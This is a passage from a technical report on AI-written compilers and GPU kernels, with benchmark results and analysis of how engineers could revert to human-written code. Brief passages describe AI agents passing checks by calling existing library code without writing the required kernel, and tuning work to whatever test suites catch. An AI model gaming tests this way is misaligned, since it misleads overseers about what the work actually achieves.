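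Results for XLA are preliminary. In choosing among equivalent versions of a program, evolved rules did 7% better than handwritten ones, as estimated by a cost model. In a contest to divide a model among chips, Magellan placed fourth out of 20 teams, as reported in *Magellan*, the slides of an earlier talk by Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025). According to the slides, nobody had yet tested these rules in the complete XLA compiler.

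It is unclear whether Google uses any of Magellan's rules. The slides call the size rule "production ready", but the paper describes the neural network as the one currently in use. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had "provided insights" for compiler strategies that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. This probably refers to Magellan, since the figure is close to Magellan's 8.79% and the acknowledgements include several of the same people. The announcement does not name Magellan or say that Google deployed the evolved code.

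If Google does use the size rule, it would be easier to replace than the neural network. LLVM's handwritten rule can replace it in the same way, but programs would be about 9.6% larger on average. Compiler engineers could also write their own short rule based on the same ideas, especially how it treats functions with a single caller, and use an autotuner to set the numbers.

### Direct edits to XLA's output

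MLGO and Magellan change how a compiler makes decisions for any program it compiles. Novikov and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve edit the intermediate representation that XLA had already produced for one model, which Google was running at scale on GPUs to answer users' requests.

The edits concerned attention, the step in which a language model computes a weighted average over the other words or word fragments in a text. The model used FlashAttention, a common algorithm that processes the text in tiles to avoid storing the full table of weights in the GPU's main memory. Engineers had written the FlashAttention kernel in Pallas, JAX's language for kernels, and had used JAX itself for the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs. XLA had translated all of this into a series of IRs, adding hardware detail at each step.

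People rarely edit such IR. Google's compiler developers designed it for debugging, to let engineers inspect what the compiler had done. Most of its names are machine-generated, it lacks the engineers' comments, and it spells out the number format and memory layout of every intermediate result. Changing the layout of one result may require matching changes to every instruction that reads it. XLA had also already made the obvious optimisations.

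AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues do not report the combined speed-up, which must lie between these figures.

During the search, the evaluator ran each edited version and the original on random inputs and compared the results. This catches most errors, because a wrong index or a missing operation usually changes the output, but it can miss errors that depend on unusual inputs. Attention, for example, raises e to the power of each score, and a score of 89 gives a result too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Programs avoid this by first subtracting the highest score from every score. If an edit removed the subtraction, the results would still match on random inputs with small scores, but the program would fail on text that produced a large one.

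Human experts therefore examined the final version and confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs, a much stronger claim than that it passed random tests. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether the experts used a formal proof or careful reading, or how long the check took. Every later edit would need the same check.

Novikov and colleagues present the result as a demonstration and suggest that compilers could adopt the optimisations later. They do not say that Google deployed the edited IR.

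If Google did use the edited IR and then lost confidence in it, engineers could recompile the original JAX code. The result would be correct by XLA's usual standards, but the kernel would take 32% longer to run. They would have to recompile anyway whenever someone changed the model or upgraded XLA, and the new IR would not contain AlphaEvolve's edits.

Matching the speed by hand would be much more work. Specialists in both compilers and GPUs would have to compare the two versions, work out which changes made the difference, and build each useful one into the Pallas kernel or an XLA pass. Google would then have an optimisation that people could understand and reuse for other models, so the work may be worth doing even if everyone trusts AlphaEvolve.

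### A C compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, where Carlini is a researcher. He ran 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model in parallel and instructed them to write a C compiler in Rust. Each agent claimed a task, worked on it, merged its changes into a shared repository and took another. Carlini supplied the tests and a few design requirements. The agents had no internet access and wrote the code without active human supervision.

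In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines. The model fees were just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including a demanding one from GCC, the standard open-source C compiler. It can also build Linux for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database.

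When the agents started compiling Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test recompiled more of those files with GCC until it located the fault. Engineers could use the same technique on any suspect compiler if they have another one they trust.

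The compiler is not in production use, and Carlini says it cannot yet replace a real one. The programs it compiles run slower than GCC's, even when GCC does no optimisation. In Carlini's version, it also relied on GCC for a small part of the Linux boot code, because its own output was over 60 KB and the limit is 32 KB. Carlini tried hard to remove such limitations, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. The project's README, *Claude's C Compiler*, advises against using the code and warns that nobody has validated its correctness.

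### What reviewers found in the compiler

Several compiler experts looked at the result, including Chris Lattner, the creator of LLVM. In a review quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Lattner was generally impressed and called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong team of undergraduates might build.

Regehr (2026) was more critical. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to test compilers. He cites an early trial in which the new compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. In these cases the compiler reported no error, but the compiled program behaved incorrectly. Its 99% pass rate on standard test suites was little indication of these failures, perhaps because the agents had spent two weeks fixing whatever bugs those suites caught.

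Regehr then ran YARPGen himself, reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool produced no further errors. So the compiler's design was sound enough to repair, which Regehr had not assumed.

The 11 bugs were basic. In one optimisation step, the compiler treated conversions between number types as if they never changed a value. But converting 256 to an 8-bit type keeps only the lowest 8 bits, which gives 0, so the compiled program could take the wrong branch. Regehr writes that most of the bugs look like the work of someone who had not read the C standard carefully, and that he does not think his group ever found one like them in GCC. In his judgement, people who work on production compilers would not consider this compiler even a useful prototype.

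He also did not try to understand the code or judge Codex's fixes beyond whether they seemed to work. That is reasonable for a hobby project, but for a compiler in production it would mean that one AI had repaired another AI's program and no person knew how either the fault or the fix worked.

The Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) examined the source and found some odd choices. For example, the compiler can do calculations with fractional constants before the program runs, which few C programs need and which adds more code that could be wrong. But each of the 32 source directories has a README that explains its design in detail. The READMEs would help engineers taking over the code, but the agents wrote them too, so the engineers would need to check them against the program.

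### VibeTensor, a runtime nobody reviewed line by line

A deep learning runtime is the software that a model's Python code relies on to create arrays, run operations on the GPU, manage its memory and compute the gradients for training. PyTorch contains the best-known one. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar runtime that AI agents wrote at NVIDIA in about two months. People set the goals and priorities but left the agents to review individual changes and run the tests. The agents kept a change if the checks passed.

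Leaving out blank lines and third-party code, the project is about twice the size of Carlini's compiler:

| Part | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Core runtime | 63,543 |
| Plugins | 17,500 |
| Python and JavaScript interfaces | 11,026 |
| Tests | 53,955 |
| Separate collection of GPU kernels | 55,882 |

The agents wrote the tests alongside the code, so a misunderstanding could affect both. Comparing some operations with PyTorch provided a more independent check. Xu and colleagues also trained three small models, including one that generates text in the style of Shakespeare. The models learned about as well as they did with PyTorch, but training took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long.

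Some of the kernels are fast on their own. One attention kernel ran 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's in one setting, though only 0.67 times as fast in another. Slow parts elsewhere in the runtime cancel out such gains. For instance, the agents ruled out certain errors by adding a lock that allows only one gradient computation at a time, which can leave the GPU idle while independent work waits. Xu and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein" effect for individually reasonable parts that perform badly together.

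Another defect appeared only in longer runs. Training adds up gradients in a buffer, and the agents' code did not always clear old data from it. An operation could match PyTorch's results in a single test and still ruin a training run many steps later. The agents fixed the defect and added a test that repeats the operation over several steps. Similar faults may remain wherever tests run an operation only once.

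Xu and colleagues advise against using VibeTensor in production because it may contain subtle errors and security problems. They released it for research and teaching.

### Replacing a program that agents wrote from scratch

Anyone who relied on either program today could easily replace it and would probably benefit. GCC and Clang can replace the C compiler, and they produce faster programs. Programs built with the old compiler would need to be rebuilt, since they would still contain its mistakes. PyTorch can replace VibeTensor, although a team would have to adapt any code that uses VibeTensor-specific features.

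This is true of both projects because the agents rebuilt familiar kinds of software, and mature versions already existed to serve as references. Agents could also write a large program with no close equivalent, and engineers would then have to understand its code or start again.

At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, just to read a 100,000-line program once. Writing a replacement would take longer. Regehr quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on software that reads and analyses C code and was still fixing bugs in it a year later. That software was only the front part of a compiler, and C at least has a published standard that defines what is correct.

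Using such programs in production is becoming more realistic. Carlini reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, while the next model's compiler built Linux. In May 2026, *VibeServe* described agents that write a complete system for serving a language model, tailored to a specific model, type of hardware and pattern of use. The user supplies a script that compares the new system's answers with those of a reference, but the paper calls full verification of a serving system's accuracy an open problem.

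VibeServe's agents start from an empty repository by default, but they can also adapt an existing serving engine. Adapting an existing engine is safer for a team that may one day have to manage without the agents, because the team can fall back on the original engine and review the agents' work as changes to code its engineers already know.

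## How AI writes GPU and accelerator kernels, and where they run

Specialists usually write the fastest kernels for one chip at a time. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write each platform's version of a kernel, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. AI agents now do some of this work, and Meta reports large gains from agent-written kernels in production. Other groups have found that such kernels are often slower than the ones companies already use, or fail inside a real system.

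### What makes a kernel fast

A kernel does arithmetic and moves data to and from the chip's main memory. The two can overlap, so the slower one sets a minimum running time. Engineers call this the roofline model, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, give it in this form:

minimum time = max(F / P, M / β)

F is the number of operations, and P is the number the chip can do per second. M is the number of bytes the kernel must move, and β is the number the memory can deliver per second.

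Suppose a chip can do 100 trillion operations and move 2 trillion bytes per second. Adding two lists of a billion two-byte numbers takes 0.01 milliseconds of arithmetic and 3 milliseconds of memory traffic, so faster arithmetic would make no difference. If the next step replaces negative results with zero, a separate kernel for it would spend another 2 milliseconds reading the results and writing them back. Fusing the two steps into one kernel avoids this extra memory traffic.

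Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so it benefits from tiling. The arithmetic for the multiplication in the XLA example takes about 0.021 milliseconds on this chip. If the kernel fetched each number from main memory every time it was needed, it would move 4.3 GB, which takes 2.1 milliseconds. Tiles of 128 by 128 reduce the traffic to about 38 MB and the transfer time to 0.019 milliseconds.

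To reach that speed, the kernel must load the next slices while it multiplies the current ones. How it does this depends on the chip. NVIDIA's H100 has a unit that copies blocks of data in the background, and its matrix instructions run across groups of 128 threads. According to *KernelEvolve*, kernels that use these features need a very different structure from kernels for the previous generation.

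Meta's own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), is even more different. When some threads on a GPU wait for memory, the hardware switches to others. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that MTIA has no such mechanism. Its small processor cores send commands to specialised units that process whole blocks of data, and the software has to order the commands well enough to keep the units busy.

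All this makes a fast kernel harder to read than its reference implementation. The reference for adding two lists is `x + y`. Zhu and colleagues show the same operation in Triton, a Python-like language for kernels, where the core takes seven statements. One does the addition, and the others work out which part of the lists to process, prevent reads past the end, and load and store the data.

Triton hides many hardware details, but a tuned kernel has to handle some of them explicitly, with buffers, wait instructions and separate code for different matrix shapes. Tuning can also change how the mathematics is done. On MTIA, a kernel can read the values of GELU, a function common in language models, from a lookup table, which is faster but may be less accurate. A reviewer has to make sure that the tuned kernel gives the same result as the short reference and that no hardware unit uses data before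 it arrives.

### How KernelEvolve finds a kernel

To use KernelEvolve, Meta's kernel-writing agent, an engineer specifies an operator (a single operation such as addition or attention), a hardware platform and a performance goal. The agent first retrieves documents about the hardware from a knowledge base of more than 100, including chip manuals, tuning advice and rules for valid kernels. It uses an index to choose which ones to retrieve. For example, if memory access is slowing a kernel on an H100, the agent fetches notes on that chip's memory features.

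The documents matter most for MTIA. The chip is proprietary, so LLMs' training data contained little or nothing about it, and without the documents LLMs tend to write GPU code that fails on it. The agent can also search Meta's code repository for kernels already in use.

An LLM then writes a candidate, usually in Triton. *KernelEvolve* lists Meta's own models and commercial ones such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 as options. Each generated file contains a plain PyTorch version of the operator, the fast kernel and a function that creates test inputs. An engineer who doubts a kernel should check the PyTorch version and the input function first, because a mistake in either would make the test misleading.

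The evaluator runs the candidate kernel and the PyTorch version on the same inputs. A candidate that crashes or gives wrong results scores zero. Any other candidate's score is the PyTorch version's running time divided by the candidate's running time. According to the paper, the evaluator compares results within tolerances that depend on the number format. Meta calls this accuracy check "bitwise", which would mean that the results match to the last digit. The paper's description is more plausible, since correct kernels can differ in the last digits.

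Profilers measure how a program uses the hardware, which shows why a candidate kernel is slow. An LLM turns the profiler's output into advice. For example, if a kernel uses only 30% of an H100's thread capacity, the LLM might identify a shortage of registers as the cause and suggest recomputing some values instead of storing them.

The search treats each candidate as a node in a tree. One of its methods, Monte Carlo tree search, mostly extends branches that have scored well but sometimes tries less explored ones. The prompt for a new candidate can include its parent's history, its siblings' results, or both. If progress stalls, the agent can leave out both and start afresh. A search covers hundreds of candidates and ends when one reaches the goal, the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

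The agent then stores what worked as reusable "skills". It also keeps the kernels, so a search for a similar operator can start from the best ones. This saves a lot of work, but a subtle error in a stored kernel could spread to later ones. The database records each candidate's parent, so engineers could trace the descendants of a suspect kernel, at least within one search.

### Meta's production figures

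Meta says KernelEvolve increased the inference throughput of its Andromeda ads model on NVIDIA GPUs by more than 60% over a version that already used PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries. On MTIA chips, the agent's kernels increased the training throughput of another ads model by over 25%. According to Meta, KernelEvolve optimises code that serves trillions of requests a day. KernelEvolve does more than Google's tiling rule for Gemini, which only adjusts a kernel.

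These are Meta's own figures for two models, and outsiders cannot check them because the models and the traffic are internal. They do imply something about the kernels involved. If kernels that take up a fraction p of the running time become s times faster, the whole program speeds up by this factor:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

An overall speed-up of 1.6 means that each request takes 37.5% less time. If GPU time limits throughput, the kernels that KernelEvolve improved must originally have taken up more than 37.5% of that time. If those kernels became four times faster, they originally took up half of it.

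Vendor libraries lack many of the operators Meta uses. Its ads models use over 200 operators just to prepare data, for example to convert page IDs into positions in a table. If the accelerator lacks a kernel for one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers, so even a mediocre kernel is valuable if it is correct. In one comparison in *KernelEvolve*, adding such servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

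Meta also tested KernelEvolve on 160 standard PyTorch operators across three hardware platforms, and all 480 combinations passed. Meta reports speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch baselines for a selection of production kernels and language-model operations.

### Most of an operator library in a few hours

Meta has a second system, TritorX, designed to cover many operators rather than to produce fast kernels. A new chip is expected to support hundreds of PyTorch operators, and a model cannot run entirely on the chip if it uses an operator the chip lacks. In *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025) tried to generate kernels for 568 of these operators on MTIA.

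TritorX gives an LLM an operator's documentation and three example kernels. A checking program rejects invalid code. It also rejects calls to existing PyTorch operators, because these would let the LLM pass without writing a kernel. The system then compiles the kernel, runs it on an MTIA chip and compares the output with that of PyTorch's CPU version. After a failure, it sends the LLM the error message or a summary of the wrong output. Each operator gets up to three attempts of 15 LLM calls each.

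Over several runs, TritorX produced kernels for 481 operators (84.7%) that passed all of PyTorch's tests for those operators, more than 20,000 tests in total. On 200 production chips, a run was 95% complete after two hours, though the last operators could take another six to eight. TritorX used two open LLMs, Meta's CWM and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. A single run covered 55% of operators with CWM and 72% with GPT-OSS, so the 84.7% result depended partly on repeated runs.

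The team had left out operators that MTIA cannot support or that were hard to test, such as those that generate random numbers. When it ran the kernels that had passed PyTorch's tests on inputs from four real models, between 16% and 20% failed on at least one input. TritorX repaired some of these, but for three of the four models about 8% to 13% still failed.

TritorX can also work with a simulator of a chip that does not exist yet. One such run covered 73.1% of the operators and exposed compiler failures and missing features, which the team reported to Meta's engineers. Designers can still act on such findings before tape-out.

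Hammond and colleagues expect AI to produce more kernels than people can review, and they call for fully automated checks. This looks premature given their own results, at least if the checks are no better than PyTorch's tests. But every new chip and model adds kernels, and requiring experts to read each one would remove much of the benefit of generating them.

Some machine-generated kernels on MTIA come from a conventional compiler rather than an AI. Zhu and colleagues report that Triton kernels run in production in about 60 types of model on the chip, where they account for half of the layers. Engineers wrote some of these kernels, and PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, generated the others. The team found their performance competitive with expert-tuned C++ kernels, so Meta can produce many kernels without an LLM.

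### How agents compare with the kernels a company already runs

Meta's 480 tests show that agents can write correct kernels, but give little evidence of how good those kernels are by production standards. To measure this, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba built Atrex-Bench from recordings of the company's own traffic on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. The benchmark has 30 operators in 440 shapes. It compares each kernel's running time with the roofline minimum and gives more weight to operators that use more GPU time. One attention operator has 36% of the weight.

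Researchers tested six LLMs as ordinary coding agents on an unnamed non-NVIDIA accelerator. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language that hardly appears in training data, so they could not simply recall existing code.

| Model | Correct results | GPU time spent in FlyDSL code | Share of hardware limit | Speed relative to production kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 10.7% | 0.85× |
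| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 5.9% | 0.99× |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 4.7% | 0.19× |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 0.33× |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 0.33× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 0.12× |

The best score, 10.7% of the hardware limit, is better than it sounds, because production kernels do not reach the limit either. On one attention task, the hand-tuned kernel from AMD's AITER library reached only about 36% of it. The last column is a better guide to whether a company could use the agents' kernels. No model matched production on that measure, though Opus 4.7 came very close.

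However, that column gives the median over only the operators each model got right, and it ignores how much GPU time each operator uses. Opus 4.7 did well on the typical operator, where memory traffic is the bottleneck. The agents were much worse at keeping the matrix units busy. On operators limited by arithmetic, which include the most heavily used ones, Opus 4.7 reached a median of 0.9% of the hardware limit, and GPT-5.5 reached 7.4%.

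The correctness figures also overstate some models' ability to write FlyDSL kernels, because many of their passing answers just called PyTorch or a vendor's existing kernel and contained little or no FlyDSL code. Calling existing code might be sensible in a deployed system.

### What a specialised agent adds

Yang and colleagues then gave two of the same models a more elaborate procedure, the Atrex-Kernel-Agent. The agent first calculates the hardware limit and writes a simple, correct kernel. In each round it profiles the kernel and looks up a suitable technique in a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 documents. It then makes one kind of change and keeps the result only if it is correct and worthwhile. When the agent has nothing left to try, a fresh copy takes over with the best kernel but without some of the notes on earlier attempts, which makes it less likely to abandon the same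 approaches.

The team tried this on three operators. With Opus 4.7, the two attention kernels went from 0.78 and 0.71 times the speed of the production versions to 1.17 and 1.27 times. The kernel for the third operator, a recurrent alternative to attention, went from 0.04 to 1.31 times. With the weaker Qwen3.7-Max, all three kernels also became faster than the production versions.

These results are impressive, but the test was narrow, with one shape per operator and a single timed run for each. The long attention task had an awkward shape that AITER's general-purpose kernel handled poorly, so a specialised kernel had room to improve on it. For the recurrent operator, the agent started from AITER's existing FlyDSL kernel for the same family of operators. It improved on that kernel, but without it the model had fallen back on PyTorch.

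### Speed that disappears inside a real system

A kernel can win a test like this and still do little to improve the system around it. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by having five agents rewrite operators from 11 models, including language models, image generators and a protein-structure model. The agents worked for 6,900 hours in total, and the paper compared their kernels with those in production software such as vLLM, which is widely used to serve language models.

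Four of the agents produced kernels that, when tested in isolation, were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production versions. The researchers then put each agent's winning kernels into the complete models, and only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Some kernels crashed on input shapes that the isolated test had never produced, and others used code that PyTorch's compiler could not process. One set passed every kernel test, but the image generator produced only textures when it used them.

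The kernels also interfered with one another. Of those that implemented a whole model layer, 37% gave wrong results once the smaller kernels inside the layer were agent-written too. When the agents built each layer on top of their finished smaller kernels, they together produced 80 correct and fast layers, up from 45.

After the researchers removed the kernels that broke the models, the average speed-up was at most 1.25 times. Language models stayed within 6% of their production speed. Gains were larger where the new kernels had accounted for most of the running time, reaching 2.2 times for an object-detection model and 1.7 times for the protein model.

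The isolated tests also ranked the agents wrongly. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code matched or beat a system called KDA at every level of those tests, yet KDA scored three times higher in complete models. KDA uses the same Claude model with added planning and review. Its speed-up was only slightly larger, 1.13 compared with 1.09, but all 11 models worked with its kernels, while only six worked with Claude Code's.

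### How much the experts contribute

A contest for AI-written kernels on NVIDIA's B200 gave a team at Baidu the chance to compare agents working with and without expert guidance. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) report these speeds relative to the kernels that the organisers supplied from FlashInfer, a library for serving language models:

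| Operator | Agents guided by experts | Fully automatic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68× | 14.54× |
| Selecting the entries for sparse attention | 18.05× | 3.81× |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.70× | 1.03× |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62× | 0.27× |
| Gated DeltaNet, generating text | 1.12× | 0.83× |

Sparse attention uses only selected parts of the text, and Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent alternative to attention. A mixture-of-experts layer sends each word fragment to a few of many small networks. Two of the automatically generated kernels were slower than the ones the organisers supplied.

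The experts designed the tests, collected reference code, wrote instructions for the agents and decided which candidates to keep, but they did not write the kernels either. When progress stopped, they switched to another LLM or programming language, or suggested new sources. The two approaches also used different search software, so the table does not isolate the effect of human guidance. The figures are the team's own measurements, not official contest scores.

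*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a result more favourable to automation. Its team wrote no code in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, but gave its agents a small set of reusable optimisation skills. The agents produced a kernel for selecting sparse attention entries that was 1,101 times as fast as PyTorch. FlashInfer's kernel was 52 times as fast as PyTorch, so the agents' kernel was about 21 times as fast as FlashInfer's.

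This result looks better than Baidu's expert-guided kernel, but the two are hard to compare because Baidu measured FlashInfer at 27 times the speed of PyTorch on this task, roughly half the other team's figure. Still, the result suggests that an expert may not have to steer each search if someone has already given the agents good general instructions.

### Why Meta's gains and the weaker results can both be true

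Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different baselines. In Baidu's tests, the expert-guided Gated DeltaNet kernel for reading prompts was 21,078 times as fast as the PyTorch version but only 13.7 times as fast as FlashInfer's. Meta's speed-ups of up to 17 times are measured against PyTorch, so they do not conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that kernels from plain agents are slower than production kernels. Meta's 60% gain is a stronger claim because the model already used optimised kernels.

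The operators also differ. Many engineers have worked on the kernels for serving popular language models, and the agents in Oliaro and colleagues' study barely improved on them. Meta's ads models contain unusual operators that nobody had time to tune. A 60% gain on one such model is consistent with the 1.7x and 2.2x speedups that Oliaro and colleagues measured in their best cases. That gain may also be one of Meta's best results, and the average across all its models could be much lower.

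Search budgets vary widely. In Atrex-Bench, GPT-5.5 wrote about 46,000 tokens, or word fragments, for each operator it got right. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* reports 414 million tokens for a single kernel, though that count may include text the agents read. KernelEvolve tries hundreds of candidates for each operator. A large budget does not help every model. In Atrex-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote more than five times as much as GPT-5.5 but solved fewer operators.

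The value of hardware knowledge is harder to assess because the evidence from Meta's two systems conflicts. *KernelEvolve* describes its MTIA documents as critical, but Hammond and colleagues found that TritorX worked best with simple prompts that included no MTIA manual. This may be because TritorX only needed to produce correct kernels, and an LLM can fix errors using the detailed messages from MTIA's compiler. Error messages don't show that a correct kernel could be four times faster, so to improve speed the successful agents relied on profilers, tuning notes and existing kernels, much of which was the work of human experts.

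Engineers who had to write the kernels themselves could use the same material, but they may find it incomplete. Hammond and colleagues note that an accelerator's documentation tends to lag behind the rest of its software, and their early attempts to explain MTIA to an LLM in a prompt took a lot of manual work.

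## Replacing AI-written kernels by hand

Engineers who stop trusting an AI-written kernel rarely have to write a new one immediately. Most such kernels replace older code, and a team can go back to that code while it decides whether the lost speed justifies a rewrite. The loss can range from almost nothing to a large part of the computing capacity behind a model.

### Where a substitute comes from

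The easiest substitute is the model's original PyTorch code. It is safer than the PyTorch copy that KernelEvolve stores with each kernel, because an LLM wrote that copy too. Vendor libraries such as cuBLAS and NVIDIA's convolution library cuDNN are often faster but cover only common operations. For a few important operations, specialists have already tuned a kernel by hand. If none of these works, someone has to write a new kernel.

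One of Meta's ads models shows how much the choice matters. It uses one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small window of weights along a sequence, here a list of things a user has done. PyTorch has an operator for this, but on an H100 it spends much of its time rearranging data in memory. Engineers know a way to speed it up: they present the sequence as an image one pixel high, so that PyTorch uses cuDNN's well-tuned code for images. *KernelEvolve* compares both versions with the AI-written kernel on the input shape that Meta uses in production. The table gives their running times as multiples of the AI-written kernel's:

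| Chip | PyTorch's 1D operator | Sequence treated as an image |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

An engineer who knows the old trick can replace the AI-written kernel on the MI350 with almost no loss of speed. On Meta's own chip, where the libraries are less mature, the operation takes nearly five times as long as with the AI-written kernel, even if the engineer uses the trick.

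Meta's production system already uses some of these substitutes. The AI-written convolution kernel suits the shapes Meta tuned it for, but it took twice as long as the library on one much larger shape. Meta therefore chooses a kernel by input shape and sends unsuitable shapes to the library or to PyTorch. In WuKong, one of its recommendation models, an AI-written kernel fuses two matrix multiplications when there are up to 64 features, and PyTorch does them separately when there are more. This keeps the fallback code in regular use, so it's less likely to have broken unnoticed by the time engineers need it for every shape.

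### Switching kernels in a serving system

*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a function, `apply()`, that picks a kernel each time a language-model server needs one. An engineer wraps an existing operation in `apply()`, and the original code becomes the fallback. For common operations from the FlashInfer library, the engineer only needs to set one environment variable.

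Before the server starts, `apply()` reads the results of earlier benchmark runs. It discards kernels whose errors exceeded a set limit and records the fastest remaining one for each input shape. When the server calls the operation, `apply()` looks up the input shape and runs the kernel recorded for it. If engineers turn `apply()` off, every call goes to the original code. The lookup adds 1 to 2 microseconds per call, and in the researchers' tests requests took less than 0.8% longer with it.

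They tested the switch on a normalisation step in a server running Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. These were the times with FlashInfer's own kernel and two AI-written ones:

| Kernel | Time per call | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

Both AI-written kernels were slower than FlashInfer's here, so going back to it would have helped. The kernels rank in the same order by time per call and by time per request, which partly supports Xing and colleagues' conclusion that a kernel's speed carries over directly to the whole server. But the slowdowns are not proportional. Compared with FlashInfer's kernel, GPT-5's adds 2.8 times as much time per call as Gemini's, but 24 times as much per request. Each request time is an average of only four requests, which may explain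 some of this difference. A team that switches kernels should measure the whole server afterwards instead of relying on the kernel's own timing.

If engineers delete only the suspect kernel, `apply()` will select the next fastest one when it next builds its list, and the same AI may have written that kernel too. Turning off `apply()` altogether is safer. Servers often record a sequence of kernel launches as a CUDA graph and replay it to save time. A recorded graph keeps launching the old kernel until the server records a new graph, so the operator should plan on a restart.

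Switching back also affects only later work. If a model was trained with a faulty kernel, any effects of the fault on its weights remain.

### What a slower kernel costs

Suppose a kernel takes up a fraction f of a program's current running time, and its substitute takes s times as long. The program's total running time then grows by this factor:

new time / current time = 1 + f(s − 1)

If f is 0.2 and s is 1.5, the factor is 1.10. A program that ran for 100 milliseconds spent 20 of them in the original kernel. The substitute takes 30, so the program now takes 110. When several kernels change at once, their f(s − 1) terms add up.

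The slowdown from replacing a kernel can depend more on the chip than on the kernel's share of the running time. If the convolution kernel took up 20% of the running time on both an H100 and MTIA v3, replacing it with the image trick would make the program 12% slower on the H100 and 74% slower on MTIA v3.

A current profile can understate a kernel's importance, because f is the kernel's share of the running time after the AI has made it faster. Suppose a group of AI-written kernels takes 20% of the running time and runs four times as fast as the old code. Going back to the old code would multiply the total running time by 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.6.

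That factor matches Meta's gain of more than 60% on its Andromeda ads model. If Meta lost the gain, it would need 1.6 times as many machines to serve the same load. Without them, it could handle only 62.5% of the requests. The old version would still work, so this counts as a functional replacement, but few companies keep that much spare hardware. Meta would probably have to ration requests or use a smaller model until engineers recovered some of the speed.

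### How much running time generated kernels can control

Andromeda may be unusually exposed. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured where seven workloads spend their time on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. They distinguished simpler operations that a generated kernel might improve, such as normalisation and table lookups, from cuBLAS, cuDNN and FlashAttention kernels, which they treated as already optimal.

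| Workload | Time in established libraries | Time that generated kernels could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, training | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Image classifier, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% |
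| Recommendation model, training | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| Recommendation model, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% |

The two language models, both transformers, spend 80% to 86% of their inference time in cuBLAS and FlashAttention. As long as an operator keeps those libraries, AI-written kernels can affect only a small part of the remaining time. That part shrinks as models grow, because larger matrix multiplications take up more of the time. In training, the libraries' share falls to 64%, mainly because updating the weights takes 18%. That step already runs close to the GPU's maximum memory speed, so a generated kernel could hardly speed it up.

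Recommendation models depend much more on operations outside the libraries. A single kernel, which looks up the stored numbers for a set of IDs and adds them together, takes 37.4% of the inference time. This makes replacement easier, since one good rewrite would cover almost two thirds of the time spent outside the libraries.

These shares are upper limits because the test programs ran ordinary PyTorch code, which not every generated kernel beats. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write kernels for 12 recommendation tasks, and five were faster than the existing code, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. They project that generated kernels would cut the recommendation model's inference time by 8.6%, compared with roughly 1% for language models. Returning the recommendation model to its existing code would then lengthen its inference time by about 9.4%.

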